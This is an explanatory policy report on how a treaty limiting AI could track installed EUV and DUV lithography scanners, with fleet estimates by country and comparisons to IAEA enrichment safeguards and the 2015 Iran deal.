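# Safeguarding installed EUV and DUV lithography machines

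## What lithography scanners do and why a treaty would track them

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer, the thin disc from which chipmakers cut finished chips. A wafer of advanced chips passes through scanners dozens of times, and the processors that train and run large AI models depend on the most precise scanners. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced kind. It shares the market for older kinds with Nikon and Canon of Japan, and Chinese firms are developing scanners of their own.

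Several researchers who study international limits on AI want governments to keep track of chipmaking machines. They usually model their proposals on nuclear safeguards, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses declarations, measurements and inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material. No comparable system exists for scanners. Under such a system, each state would have to declare the machines in its fabs (factories that make chips on wafers), and inspectors would check that the machines stay there.

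### How a scanner prints a pattern

A scanner is essentially a projector, as ASML explains in *Lithography principles*. Light passes through a mask, a plate carrying the blueprint of one layer of the chip. Optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating. The scanner then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, repeating this until the wafer is full. Other tools develop the coating and etch the pattern into the material beneath, and the wafer returns to the scanner for its next layer.

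How fine a pattern the scanner can print depends on a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature size, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The coefficient k1 represents everything else in the process, and ASML puts its physical limit at 0.25.

The two machines that matter most here are the standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner and the immersion scanner, which is the best of the deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The EUV scanner uses 13.5 nm light and has a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.33, so its resolution limit is 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or 10.2 nm. The immersion scanner uses 193 nm light and has an NA of 1.35, so its limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or 35.7 nm.

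Real machines come fairly close to these limits. ASML quotes a resolution of 13 nm for the EUV machine in *EUV lithography systems* and 38 nm for an immersion model in *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*. Those figures imply a k1 of about 0.32 for EUV and 0.27 for immersion. Immersion machines therefore have almost no room left to print finer features in a single exposure. A chipmaker who wants finer features must either buy EUV machines or expose the same layer more than once.

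### EUV, immersion and dry machines

EUV machines use mirrors instead of lenses because most materials absorb EUV light. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* describes a set of mirrors in a vacuum chamber, each with more than 100 layers of material and polished to a smoothness of less than an atom's thickness. The newest EUV machines, which ASML sells as "High NA", raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55.

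DUV machines use lenses, and in an immersion scanner the light crosses a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, a method ASML developed in 2003. Without the water, the numerical aperture (NA) cannot exceed 1, and the resolution formula then limits 193 nm light to features of about 48 nm or larger. Dry DUV machines, which have no water film, have resolutions well above that limit. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* lists a 193 nm dry model with a resolution of 65 nm and several 248 nm models with resolutions of 110 nm or finer. Dry machines cost less to buy and maintain, and fabs with EUV still use them for a chip's coarser layers.

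| Type | Wavelength | NA | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, High NA | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm |
| EUV, standard | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm |
| DUV, immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 38 nm |
| DUV, dry | 193 nm | below 1 | 65 nm |
| DUV, dry | 248 nm | below 1 | 110 nm or finer |

The Taipei Times (2024) gave the price of a standard EUV machine as €170 million, but more recent sales imply a higher figure. In a *Form 6-K* (2026) filing, ASML reported €11.6 billion of EUV sales in 2025 on 48 machines, or roughly €242 million each. Four of the 48 were High NA machines, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, and these raise the average. DUV sales came to €12.0 billion on 279 machines, or about €43 million each. DUV prices vary widely, since 47% of the units were immersion scanners and the rest were cheaper dry ones. ASML also counts "i-line" machines as DUV, although they use light of a longer wavelength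 than either DUV type in the table, so a treaty that used the company's categories would cover equipment with little bearing on AI.

Scanners also vary in size. The first High NA EUV machine weighed 150,000 kg, and the Taipei Times reported that its installation took 250 crates, 250 engineers and six months. That is probably near the upper end, since the machine was the first of its kind. DUV scanners are smaller and need no vacuum chamber around their optics, but the lens system of the best ones still stands more than 1.2 metres tall and weighs over a tonne. Both kinds are hard to move, though an immersion DUV scanner would be easier to move unnoticed.

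### Multi-patterning and the gap in an EUV-only registry

Registering only the EUV machines would not be enough, because DUV machines can print features finer than their single-exposure resolution by multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures.

An immersion scanner with a resolution of 38 nm can print parallel lines 38 nm wide with 38 nm gaps, so the pattern repeats every 76 nm. The finest metal lines in a 7 nm-class chip need to repeat about every 40 nm. ("7 nm" is a trade name for a generation of technology, not a measurement of any part of the chip.) To print them, the chipmaker can divide the layer between two masks, each with every other line. The scanner prints one set, other tools etch it, the wafer gets a fresh coating, and the scanner prints the second set in the gaps. The lines from each exposure are still 76 nm apart, center to center, but together they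 form a pattern that repeats every 38 nm. In another version, the chipmaker deposits a thin film on the sides of each printed line, which doubles the number of lines, and uses further exposures to trim the excess.

Each extra pass with 193 nm light adds cost because it takes another mask and more time on the scanner and the etching tools. It also has to line up with the previous pass to within a few nanometres, and alignment errors ruin chips. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, by the ASML engineers Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es, describes the many masks and passes that 193 nm light requires at small feature sizes, and presents EUV as a way to eliminate several of those steps. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells EUV scanners, but chipmakers with unrestricted access to EUV have also chosen it.

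The extra cost has not stopped determined chipmakers. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production of 7 nm chips in 2018 using only immersion DUV scanners. Nvidia's A100, which was widely used for AI training after its launch in 2020, was made with that process. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that export controls have cut off from EUV, has since made 7 nm-class processors for Huawei, including AI chips. If a treaty registered only EUV machines, a state could make such chips on scanners that inspectors had never listed.

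A treaty violator may need only a small number of immersion scanners. ASML advertises that its latest immersion machines can process more than 6,000 wafers a day. If a chip design needed 30 immersion exposures per wafer, a figure used here only for illustration, one scanner at that rate could handle the fine layers of about 200 wafers a day, or 6,000 a month. A real fab would manage less, particularly a secret one, and it would need many other tools. Multi-patterning helps inspectors somewhat, because it raises the number of scanners a violator needs for a given output.

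A sensible registry would therefore begin with EUV and immersion scanners. At ASML's 2025 sales rate, that means roughly 180 new machines a year, compared with 48 for EUV alone. The case for adding dry scanners is weaker. With a resolution of 65 nm, a dry machine would need at least four interleaved exposures to match the finest lines of a 7 nm-class chip, and alignment errors would mount with each exposure. Inspectors might still want to know about dry machines as a clue to secret fabs, which would probably need some for their coarser layers.

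### What the treaty proposals ask for

Proposals for AI agreements mostly concern chips. They include chipmaking machines as a supporting measure, because a count of existing chips loses its value if a state can secretly make more.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, develops this reasoning furthest. Appendix G sketches a hypothetical agreement under which each state would give an international organisation a regularly updated list of its most advanced AI chips and "the machines that make them", with the location, technical details and identifying code of each. Baker then considers how a state might cheat. It could declare its machines but under-report their output, so inspectors might put instruments on the machines or their power systems and monitor what the fab buys and ships. It could hide extra machines inside a declared fab, which Baker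 suggests countering with searches, checks of the building's layout for secret rooms, and monitoring of everything that crosses the perimeter. If the state built an entire secret fab, other governments would have to rely on satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, and inspections of suspect sites. A state could also report a machine as scrapped but keep it, so Baker proposes that inspectors watch the destruction.

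Baker thinks that combining several of these layers, including the methods for finding undeclared machines, could give at least a 90% chance of detecting each attempt. This is a judgement based on analogy with nuclear arms control, and no one has tried the methods in a fab. Baker presents the scheme to show that verification could work and calls it "not a policy suggestion".

Counting scanners is appealing partly because there are far fewer of them than chips. In another calculation, Baker assumes 2.5 billion chips in the world, a deliberately high figure, and a violation that requires between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching it. ASML sold only 327 scanners of all types in 2025. However, even a handful of missing scanners could matter, and random sampling is a poor way to find so few. If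 one scanner in a group of 1,000 had disappeared, inspectors would have to check 900 of them for a 90% chance of noticing. In practice they would have to account for every machine, and they plausibly could with numbers this small.

The draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more specific about equipment. In the notes to Article VI, the drafters suggest starting with the production of high-bandwidth memory (an AI chip component made mostly by two or three companies), processor fabrication and the later assembly steps, "along with key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". They would allow sales of chips and chipmaking equipment only to parties to the treaty. Chip sales between parties would be presumed approved, but equipment sales would not.

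The drafters treat equipment more strictly because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can produce new ones for many. They worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry with the other parties' approval, and then withdraw. This is a good argument for tracking scanners, but scanner controls affect only future production, not the chips that a state already holds. Even the drafters' fallback option, a ban on all new AI chips, would require some monitoring of fabs to confirm that they had closed or were making only other kinds of chip.

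Two reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose leaders also wrote the book, consider the machines as part of the chip supply chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training, locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Its overview of the agreement includes export controls on "AI chips and chip manufacturing inputs". The earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), covers how to check compliance. Scher and Thiergart would establish where chips are at some starting point, through inspections or by monitoring fabs, and track them from then on. They prefer this to searching for secret data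 centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow, and they list tracking that chain among the measures that need early work.

These sources offer little text that a scanner annex could copy. Baker's appendix never mentions lithography, and Baker calls the choice of equipment to monitor "an open question". The notes to Article VI name EUV machines but omit DUV machines, which can also make advanced chips through multi-patterning. "Chip manufacturing inputs" could mean scanners, etching tools or chemicals. A working agreement would have to specify which models it covers, how soon a state must report a sale or a move, and how many missing machines amount to a breach.

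### Three ways to break the rules

Scanner safeguards would have to deal with three kinds of violation, and each calls for different evidence.

A state might leave a scanner out of its declaration. It could have bought the machine before the agreement began, acquired it through a middleman or built it at home. Inspectors cannot put a seal on a machine they do not know about, so they would have to compare the state's declaration with outside information, above all the toolmakers' records of what they delivered and to whom.

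A state might instead declare a scanner honestly and later move it to a secret site. In this case, inspectors already know which machine to track and where it is. They must then maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the machine has been and whether anyone has touched it. Their task is easier because scanners are heavy and laborious to reinstall.

The remaining possibility is that a declared scanner stays in its declared fab and prints forbidden chips. Its location would not reveal this, because the same scanner can print a phone processor on one wafer and an AI processor on the next, depending on the mask. Article VI's drafters note that finished AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory capacity and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, so inspectors would probably learn more from a fab's output than from its scanners. Machine accounting mainly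 guards against undeclared and relocated scanners. It helps detect forbidden work only where a scanner's own operating data can show how heavily the fab has used it.

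## How many scanners exist and where they are

ASML counted 314 EUV scanners running worldwide in mid-2026, none of them in mainland China. Immersion scanners number between 1,100 and 2,000 by a rough calculation, and China has received about 340 of them. There are probably several thousand dry scanners, but any figure is close to guesswork.

Only the EUV figure is a real count. The others are estimates, because chipmakers rarely publish lists of their equipment. An outsider has to add up the machines that vendors sold each year, subtract those that owners have since retired, and divide the rest among countries in proportion to regional sales. Each step introduces errors, and the division among countries introduces the worst ones.

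### Adding up sales

ASML's sales in the last two full years break down as follows:

| Year | EUV | Immersion | Dry and i-line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 44 | 129 | 245 | 418 |
| 2025 | 48 | about 131 | about 148 | 327 |

ASML's finance chief, Dassen, gives the EUV and DUV totals in *Financial performance*, a chapter of the 2025 annual report. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, give the 2024 immersion figure in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The 2025 split uses ASML's 47% immersion share of DUV units. Total DUV sales fell by a quarter from 2024 to 2025, but sales of immersion machines, which matter most for a treaty, held steady.

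ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines and around 130 immersion machines. It sold 170 scanners of all types in the first half of 2026, 79 in the first quarter and 91 in the second, compared with 153 in the first half of 2025. ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists 17 of the 170 as used. Adding the annual totals counts used machines twice, because each one already appears in the total for the year when ASML first sold it. At the rate of early 2026, this would inflate the sum by about a tenth.

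### The EUV fleet

ASML is the only EUV vendor, so its records cover the whole fleet. The count of 314 comes from an internal ASML presentation that Bloomberg described in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. The presentation also listed 26 retired machines, for a total of 340. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet has since said that ASML knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, according to *ASML CEO富凯* (2026), which the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 published in December.

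The figures became public during a dispute. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had asked ASML executives whether an EUV machine had reached China. Other US officials told Bloomberg they had information that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV systems, including gear for transporting them, but declined to show evidence. ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. SMIC bought one EUV machine, but it remains in the Netherlands. ASML's count is probably right, because the company stays in contact with the machines and customers need its help to move them. But the count is ASML's statement about its own compliance, and the US government has already declined to take it on trust.

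The fleet is also young and growing quickly, with 92 of the 340 machines sold in 2024 and 2025. ASML plans to increase its EUV capacity by 30% for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 standard machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. If it builds and sells that many and owners retire none, more than 500 EUV scanners will be in use by the end of 2028.

Dividing the fleet among countries is harder. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* gives the regional split of ASML's system sales for the first quarter of 2026 as 45% to South Korea, 23% to Taiwan, 19% to China and 12% to the United States. China cannot buy EUV machines, so dropping its share and dividing the 314 machines in proportion to the rest would put 174 in South Korea, 89 in Taiwan and 47 in the United States.

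Allocating installed EUV scanners by a single quarter's sales almost certainly gives the wrong answer, because those sales mostly reflect which companies are expanding, in this case South Korean memory makers. TSMC was the largest buyer of EUV machines for years and does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan. The method fails even more clearly for Europe, where ASML sold nothing in 2026, according to DCD's *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*, but Intel already runs EUV machines in Ireland. An accurate allocation would require data on deliveries to each site since the first machine. Without that data, we can say only that most EUV scanners are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, with small numbers in Japan and Europe.

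### The immersion fleet

This estimate of immersion scanner sales relies on a rough assumption about the early years. If ASML's annual sales had risen in a straight line from the technique's debut in 2003 to 129 machines in 2024, they would have averaged about 65 a year. An average of 50 to 80 would put total sales from 2004 to 2024 between 1,050 and 1,680 machines, and ASML sold another 131 in 2025.

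Retired machines still have to be subtracted, but ASML's sales figures do not show how many there are. Owners have retired 26 of the 340 EUV machines, or 8%. The same rate would reduce the low end of the immersion estimate to about 1,100, while the high end, which assumes no retirements, is about 1,800. The EUV rate may overstate immersion retirements, since the earliest EUV machines were development models with short service lives, or understate them, since some immersion scanners are much older than any EUV machine in production use.

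Nikon also makes immersion scanners, but Canon does not. AEI puts ASML's share of immersion shipments at 90%, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* estimates its share of the market at 98.7%. Nikon's fleet could therefore be between about 15 and 200 machines. A number near 200 seems more likely, because Nikon was a stronger competitor when immersion was new.

### China's immersion scanners

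The most detailed estimate for China comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a research group that wants tighter export controls. It estimates that vendors have delivered 343 immersion scanners to China since 2012. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gives the breakdown: 270 of ASML's NXT:1980i model, 22 of the newer NXT:2050i and six of the NXT:2000i. The remaining 45 or so are presumably older models. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports the same total and says the 270 NXT:1980i machines can make 7 nm processors. The number of scanners still running is unknown.

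The CTS figures also imply that more than half of the machines arrived in just two years, about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025. AEI reached the same number for 2024 by another route. It took ASML's worldwide sales of 129 and multiplied them by China's share, 70%. The share matches one that the US House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) published after obtaining sales data from ASML and four other toolmakers:

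| China's share of ASML units | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All scanners | 29% | 44% | 59% |

These percentages fit ASML's published totals. For 2024 they imply 90 immersion and 157 dry machines, and the sum, 247, is 59% of 418. The committee also found that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero because of export restrictions. This would explain why CTS attributes all of the 2024 intake to one model. However, CTS may have started from the committee's percentages too, so its agreement with AEI is weaker evidence than it looks.

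Sales figures offer a separate check. CTS estimates that the 179 machines from 2024 and 2025 cost more than €11.6 billion, or about €65 million each. ASML sold roughly €17 billion worth of systems to China in those years, which leaves about €5.4 billion for dry scanners and measuring equipment. That is plausible, so the estimate for these two years is probably roughly right. The 164 machines from before 2024 are harder to check.

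AEI describes the Chinese fleet only as "several hundred" machines, applying the phrase to DUV scanners generally in one place and to immersion scanners in another. It fits the immersion fleet, but the full DUV fleet must be much larger.

Western vendors' records will also miss a growing number of Chinese-made machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, a July 2026 Reuters report by Potkin, cites one source as saying that China had begun mass production. Tom's Hardware mentions five machines, about 4% of what ASML deploys in a typical year. Neither company involved has confirmed the report or shown a machine publicly. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion scanner since 2025, so Chinese fabs have at least one, but the number is probably still small.

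### The figure of 1,400

A figure of about 1,400 ASML systems in China was circulating in June 2026, but it was more than two years old. Shen Bo, ASML's China president, gave it in a November 2023 interview, published as TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). As the title indicates, the figure includes metrology machines, which only measure what scanners have printed, so it is not a count of scanners.

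A second wrong figure also came from the interview. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) quoted Shen as projecting 600 DUV machines in China and presumed that the country had fewer than 600 scanners at the time. ASML then explained that 600 was its target for yearly production worldwide and that a mistranslation had caused the confusion. The article kept the presumption, although the projection it was apparently based on had been corrected.

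The figure of 1,400 ASML machines in China in 2023 still allows a rough estimate of the number of scanners. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives sales of 535 systems, presumably including metrology, of which 327 (61%) were scanners. If scanners made up between 50% and 70% of ASML's machines in China in 2023, there were 700 to 980 of them. Sales added 247 in 2024 and, assuming that China took about the same share of dry machines as in the previous two years, about 175 in 2025. China would then have had between 1,100 and 1,400 ASML scanners at the end of 2025, before subtracting any that were retired. The upper end matches the 2023 figure for all machines only by coincidence.

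Subtracting the 343 immersion machines leaves 750 to 1,100 dry and i-line scanners. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* quotes a supply-chain executive as saying that most Chinese production lines use ASML or Nikon machines, so the true number of dry scanners in the country is higher. But Fouquet puts ASML's share of the Chinese market over nearly 30 years at close to 100%, which would leave little for Nikon.

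### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Some of these scanners belong to foreign companies. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC runs a fab in Nanjing. Regional sales figures are normally based on where the fab is, so machines at these sites are counted under China regardless of who owns them.

Analysts often treat scanners delivered to China as scanners owned by Chinese companies. AEI attributes China's 70% share to "Chinese entities" and the 90 machines to "SMIC and its peers". WinFuture describes the 343 machines both as deliveries to China and as the holdings of Chinese chipmakers. The House committee's data give some sense of the possible error. State-owned firms accounted for 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, so foreign-owned fabs and private Chinese companies together accounted for at most 31%. If the same proportion held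 for immersion scanners over the whole period, as many as 100 of the 343 could belong to owners other than the Chinese state. The foreign share alone would be smaller, though it may have been higher before the 2024 buying surge.

Under a treaty based on territory, China would have to declare every scanner on its soil, so ownership would not change the count. Ownership would matter for access and for judging risk, since staff at a South Korean company's headquarters could confirm which scanners are in its Chinese fab.

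### Estimates by type and vendor

The number of dry machines outside China is the least certain part of this estimate. If ASML sold between 100 and 200 dry and i-line machines a year over the past two decades, it delivered between 2,000 and 4,000. The House committee puts ASML's share of the lithography market at about 83%. If that were a share of units, Nikon and Canon would together have sold about 86 machines in 2024. The real number was probably higher, because their machines are mostly cheaper types. Over 20 years, they have likely sold more than 1,500.

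| Fleet | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EUV, worldwide | 314 operating, 26 retired | ASML presentation, via Tom's Hardware |
| EUV, mainland China | 0 | Same |
| ASML immersion, worldwide | 1,100–1,800 | Calculation from recent sales and an assumed average for 2004–2024 |
| Nikon immersion, worldwide | 15–200 | Market shares from American Enterprise Institute and Tom's Hardware |
| Immersion, mainland China | about 340 delivered | CTS, via WinFuture |
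| Chinese-made immersion | a handful | Potkin; Tom's Hardware |
| ASML dry and i-line, worldwide | 2,000–4,000 | Calculation from recent sales |
| ASML dry and i-line, mainland China | 750–1,100 | Calculation from TMTPost and Select Committee on the CCP |
| Nikon and Canon dry and i-line | more than 1,500 | Calculation from market share; very weak |

By these figures, China has between a fifth and a third of all ASML immersion scanners. Most of the others are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States, but the sales data are too coarse to show how many are in each.

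### Why public counts disagree

Many of the contradictions come from confusing shares of revenue with shares of machines. Sources give three different figures for China's share of ASML's business in 2024. The House committee's 59% is a share of scanners. Caixin's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) gives 36%, a share of total revenue, which includes service and upgrades. WinFuture gives 41% and calls it a share of delivered systems, but it is almost certainly a share of system revenue. China's share is much higher by units than by revenue because it buys none of the expensive EUV machines.

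The same confusion affects the 2025 figure. Caixin calls China's 33% a share of revenue, while CGTN (2026) calls it a share of system sales. China would account for €10.8 billion on the first reading and €8.1 billion on the second. The difference is worth about 40 immersion scanners at €65 million each.

Timing also complicates the count. ASML counts a machine when it recognises the revenue, which may be well after the machine ships. During a long installation, a scanner might be counted as shipped but not yet sold or operating. A buyer that is stockpiling could leave machines uninstalled for longer. Each country's share of sales also varies widely by quarter. China's fell from 36% to 19% in a single quarter, according to Caixin's *ASML’s China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026), so an estimate based on one quarter can be out by half.

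A tally by model can also go out of date when machines are upgraded after delivery. Dassen reports a "significant number" of upgrades in 2025 that brought EUV machines already in customers' fabs up to the latest model. ASML therefore counted some revenue under its installed base that would otherwise have counted as EUV system sales.

Secrecy makes these figures hard to correct. Fabs treat their equipment lists as commercial secrets because rivals could use them to work out a fab's capacity and plans. ASML gave the House committee sales data, but the committee published percentages and left out the number of machines at each site. Country totals also don't identify which fab received a scanner. The committee notes that Chinese manufacturers bought the NXT:1980i in bulk "purportedly" for older kinds of chip, but the public figures can't be used to check whether a given machine went where the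 buyer said.

### Fixing the starting inventory

Inspectors would need ASML, Nikon and Canon to each supply a list of every scanner they have built, with its serial number, model, delivery site and installation date. If a handful of missing scanners matters, a range of 1,100 to 1,800 is too wide to serve as a starting inventory, and a better estimate would not solve the problem.

For each machine, the vendor should also give the last location it can confirm and how it knows. A service visit last month is good evidence, whereas an invoice from 2009 shows only where the machine was first delivered. ASML could probably already meet this standard for its EUV machines. Its records may be much less complete for old DUV machines that have changed hands or that the owner maintains without ASML.

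The totals then have to balance:

machines built = operating + in storage or transit + retired + unaccounted for

ASML's EUV figures add up only if the middle category is empty, because 314 and 26 already make 340. Yet the machine that SMIC bought is somewhere in the Netherlands, and at any time others are in crates or partly installed. ASML may have counted these among the 314 or left them out of the 340. Inspectors would have to agree on definitions with the vendors before comparing numbers. They would also want to know what happened to the 26 retired machines, because an owner could put a retired scanner back into use unless someone had dismantled or disabled it.

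Every list of scanners would need the same cut-off date. At its 2026 capacity, ASML adds about five EUV and eleven immersion scanners to the world's fleet each month. A vendor list from January and a state declaration from June would therefore differ by dozens of machines even if everyone were honest. With matching dates, inspectors could compare the two lists line by line and ask about any machine that appears on only one.

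That comparison would not work for Chinese-built scanners, because no foreign vendor has a record of them. Chinese manufacturers would have to open their production records to inspectors, who might check them against purchases of hard-to-make parts such as lenses and light sources.

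## What carries over from nuclear safeguards on uranium enrichment

After taking a starting inventory of scanners, inspectors would need to keep checking it for years. The IAEA has long done something similar at uranium enrichment plants. Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a gas, in thousands of centrifuges connected in groups called cascades. Uranium with up to 5% U-235 can fuel most power reactors, and uranium with around 90% can be used in a bomb. The same centrifuges can make both, much as one scanner can print both phone chips and AI chips.

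Most of the IAEA's methods have a plausible equivalent for scanners, but its central method, accounting for uranium, does not. A closer model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which inspectors tracked the centrifuges as well as the uranium.

### How the IAEA checks a centrifuge plant

Inspectors at an enrichment plant check whether the operator has diverted declared uranium, run undeclared uranium through the plant, or enriched uranium beyond the declared level. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for designers and operators, groups these checks under design information; material accounting; and surveillance, containment and monitoring.

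Safeguards begin with a declaration, in which a state must tell the IAEA where its nuclear facilities are and how much material each one holds. Baker points out that even a false declaration helps inspectors, because it commits the state to a detailed lie that a single visit might disprove.

The state also submits the design of each plant, and it must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors compare the design with the real building during and after construction. They mostly rely on visual inspection, simple length measurements and satellite images, though they sometimes bring equipment that can detect hidden rooms.

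The core of the system is the material balance. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the operator counts and measures all the material on site and sends the IAEA an itemised list. Inspectors check the list against their own measurements and the plant's records of what came in and went out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

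The uranium unaccounted for at an enrichment plant should be close to zero, because enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium. It only divides the U-235 unevenly between the enriched product and the depleted leftovers, or tails. Suppose a plant turns 100 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 711 kg of U-235, into 10.85 tonnes of product at 4.5% U-235 and 89.15 tonnes of tails at 0.25%. The product then holds 488 kg of U-235 and the tails 223 kg, for a total of 711 kg. If inspectors found only 413 kg in the product, 75 kg would be missing. The IAEA considers that much U-235 in low-enriched uranium enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

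According to Baker, inspectors make quick, rough checks of many containers to catch a large theft from a few, and careful measurements of a random sample to catch small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion.

Weighing containers does not show how the operator has connected the centrifuges, and an operator can rearrange them to make bomb-grade uranium. The IAEA therefore makes some visits to enrichment plants at very short notice, under an arrangement called limited frequency unannounced access. Inspectors can enter the cascade halls and look for changes to the equipment. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which looks for uranium particles that the state's declarations do not explain.

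Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. If these show that nobody has touched a container, inspectors don't need to measure its contents again. At some plants, the IAEA also fits instruments to the pipes to measure the enrichment of the gas as it flows.

The table pairs these methods, and some from the Iran deal, with their closest scanner equivalents. No treaty yet applies any measure in the right-hand column.

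| Method for enrichment | Closest equivalent for scanners |
|---|---|
| Declaration of facilities and uranium stocks | Declaration of fabs and of every scanner by serial number |
| Material balance | None. Counts of wafers and exposures are partial substitutes |
| Design information verification | Comparison of a fab's floor plan and planned scanner positions with the real building |
| Unannounced access to cascade halls | Unannounced access to the lithography area |
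| Environmental sampling | None. Residues might show that a building made chips, but not which chips |
| Seals and cameras | Seals on idle or stored scanners, cameras on the exits large enough for one |
| Enrichment monitors on pipes | Operating data from the scanner |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production (Iran deal) | Monitoring of scanner factories and of lens and light-source makers |
| Reporting of nuclear-related purchases (Iran deal) | Reporting of sales of scanners and major parts |
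| Significant quantity and timeliness goal | Threshold quantity and a deadline for noticing a missing machine |

Some of these equivalents are weaker than the nuclear safeguards they are based on. An unannounced visit to a cascade hall can reveal what the plant is set up to make, because the piping depends on the product. A visit to a lithography area would show how many scanners the fab has but not what they print, which depends on masks and settings that chipmakers guard closely.

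### Why a fab has no material balance

A scanner uses electricity and light to change a coating on a wafer, and the coating later comes off. The process leaves no stock of material for inspectors to check against records at the end of the year.

Inspectors could track wafers in place of uranium by comparing the blank wafers a fab buys with the finished wafers it ships, the ones it scraps and the ones still in process. This could miss a secret fab, because blank wafers are an ordinary commodity that it could buy for itself. Even if every wafer at a declared fab were accounted for, the count would not show whether the wafers carried permitted chips.

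Counting exposures might work better. If a fab reports making 1,000 wafers with 40 immersion exposures each, its scanners should have recorded about 40,000 exposures. If they recorded 60,000, the fab would have to explain the other 20,000. Some of the excess would be legitimate, because fabs run tests and strip and reprint faulty layers. A larger weakness is that the count comes from the machine's own records, which an owner might alter. A uranium balance relies on conservation of mass, and inspectors can check it with their own scales.

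Scanners also leave no useful trace of their work. EUV machines produce light by vaporising droplets of tin with a laser, but tin is so common in electronics that finding some in a building would prove little. Photographic coatings and etching chemicals might suggest that someone had made chips there, but inspectors could not use them to tell whether those chips were AI processors or parts for washing machines.

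Scanners are easier to safeguard than uranium in one respect, because they can be counted individually. An enrichment plant handles uranium in bulk, so small measurement errors are normal, and inspectors have to judge whether a discrepancy is an error or a theft. If a fab has declared ten scanners and inspectors find nine, measurement error can't explain the difference. The IAEA already counts reactor fuel assemblies this way, tracking them by serial number, and American and Soviet inspectors did the same kind of counting with missiles.

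### The Iran deal and the loss of continuity of knowledge

Inspectors could not tell from counting uranium at Iran's known enrichment plants whether the country had spare centrifuges for a secret one. Iran's July 2015 deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States therefore extended monitoring to the centrifuges themselves, including surplus ones in storage. The monitoring also covered the production of two critical parts: rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin, and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a rotor.

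The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes how the agency continuously monitored the places and equipment that Iran used to make rotor tubes and bellows. This monitoring, under paragraph 80.2 of the nuclear deal's first annex, was meant to confirm that Iran made these parts only for activities the deal allowed. Iran also had to report a wide range of nuclear-related purchases to an oversight body. The same approach to scanners would cover machines in crates, the factories that assemble new ones and the firms that supply their hardest-to-make parts.

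The arrangement worked in full for a little over three years, from 16 January 2016 to 8 May 2019. The United States had announced its withdrawal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments step by step. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped honouring them altogether, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts. In June 2022 Iran removed all of the agency's surveillance equipment. The IAEA concluded that it had permanently lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows.

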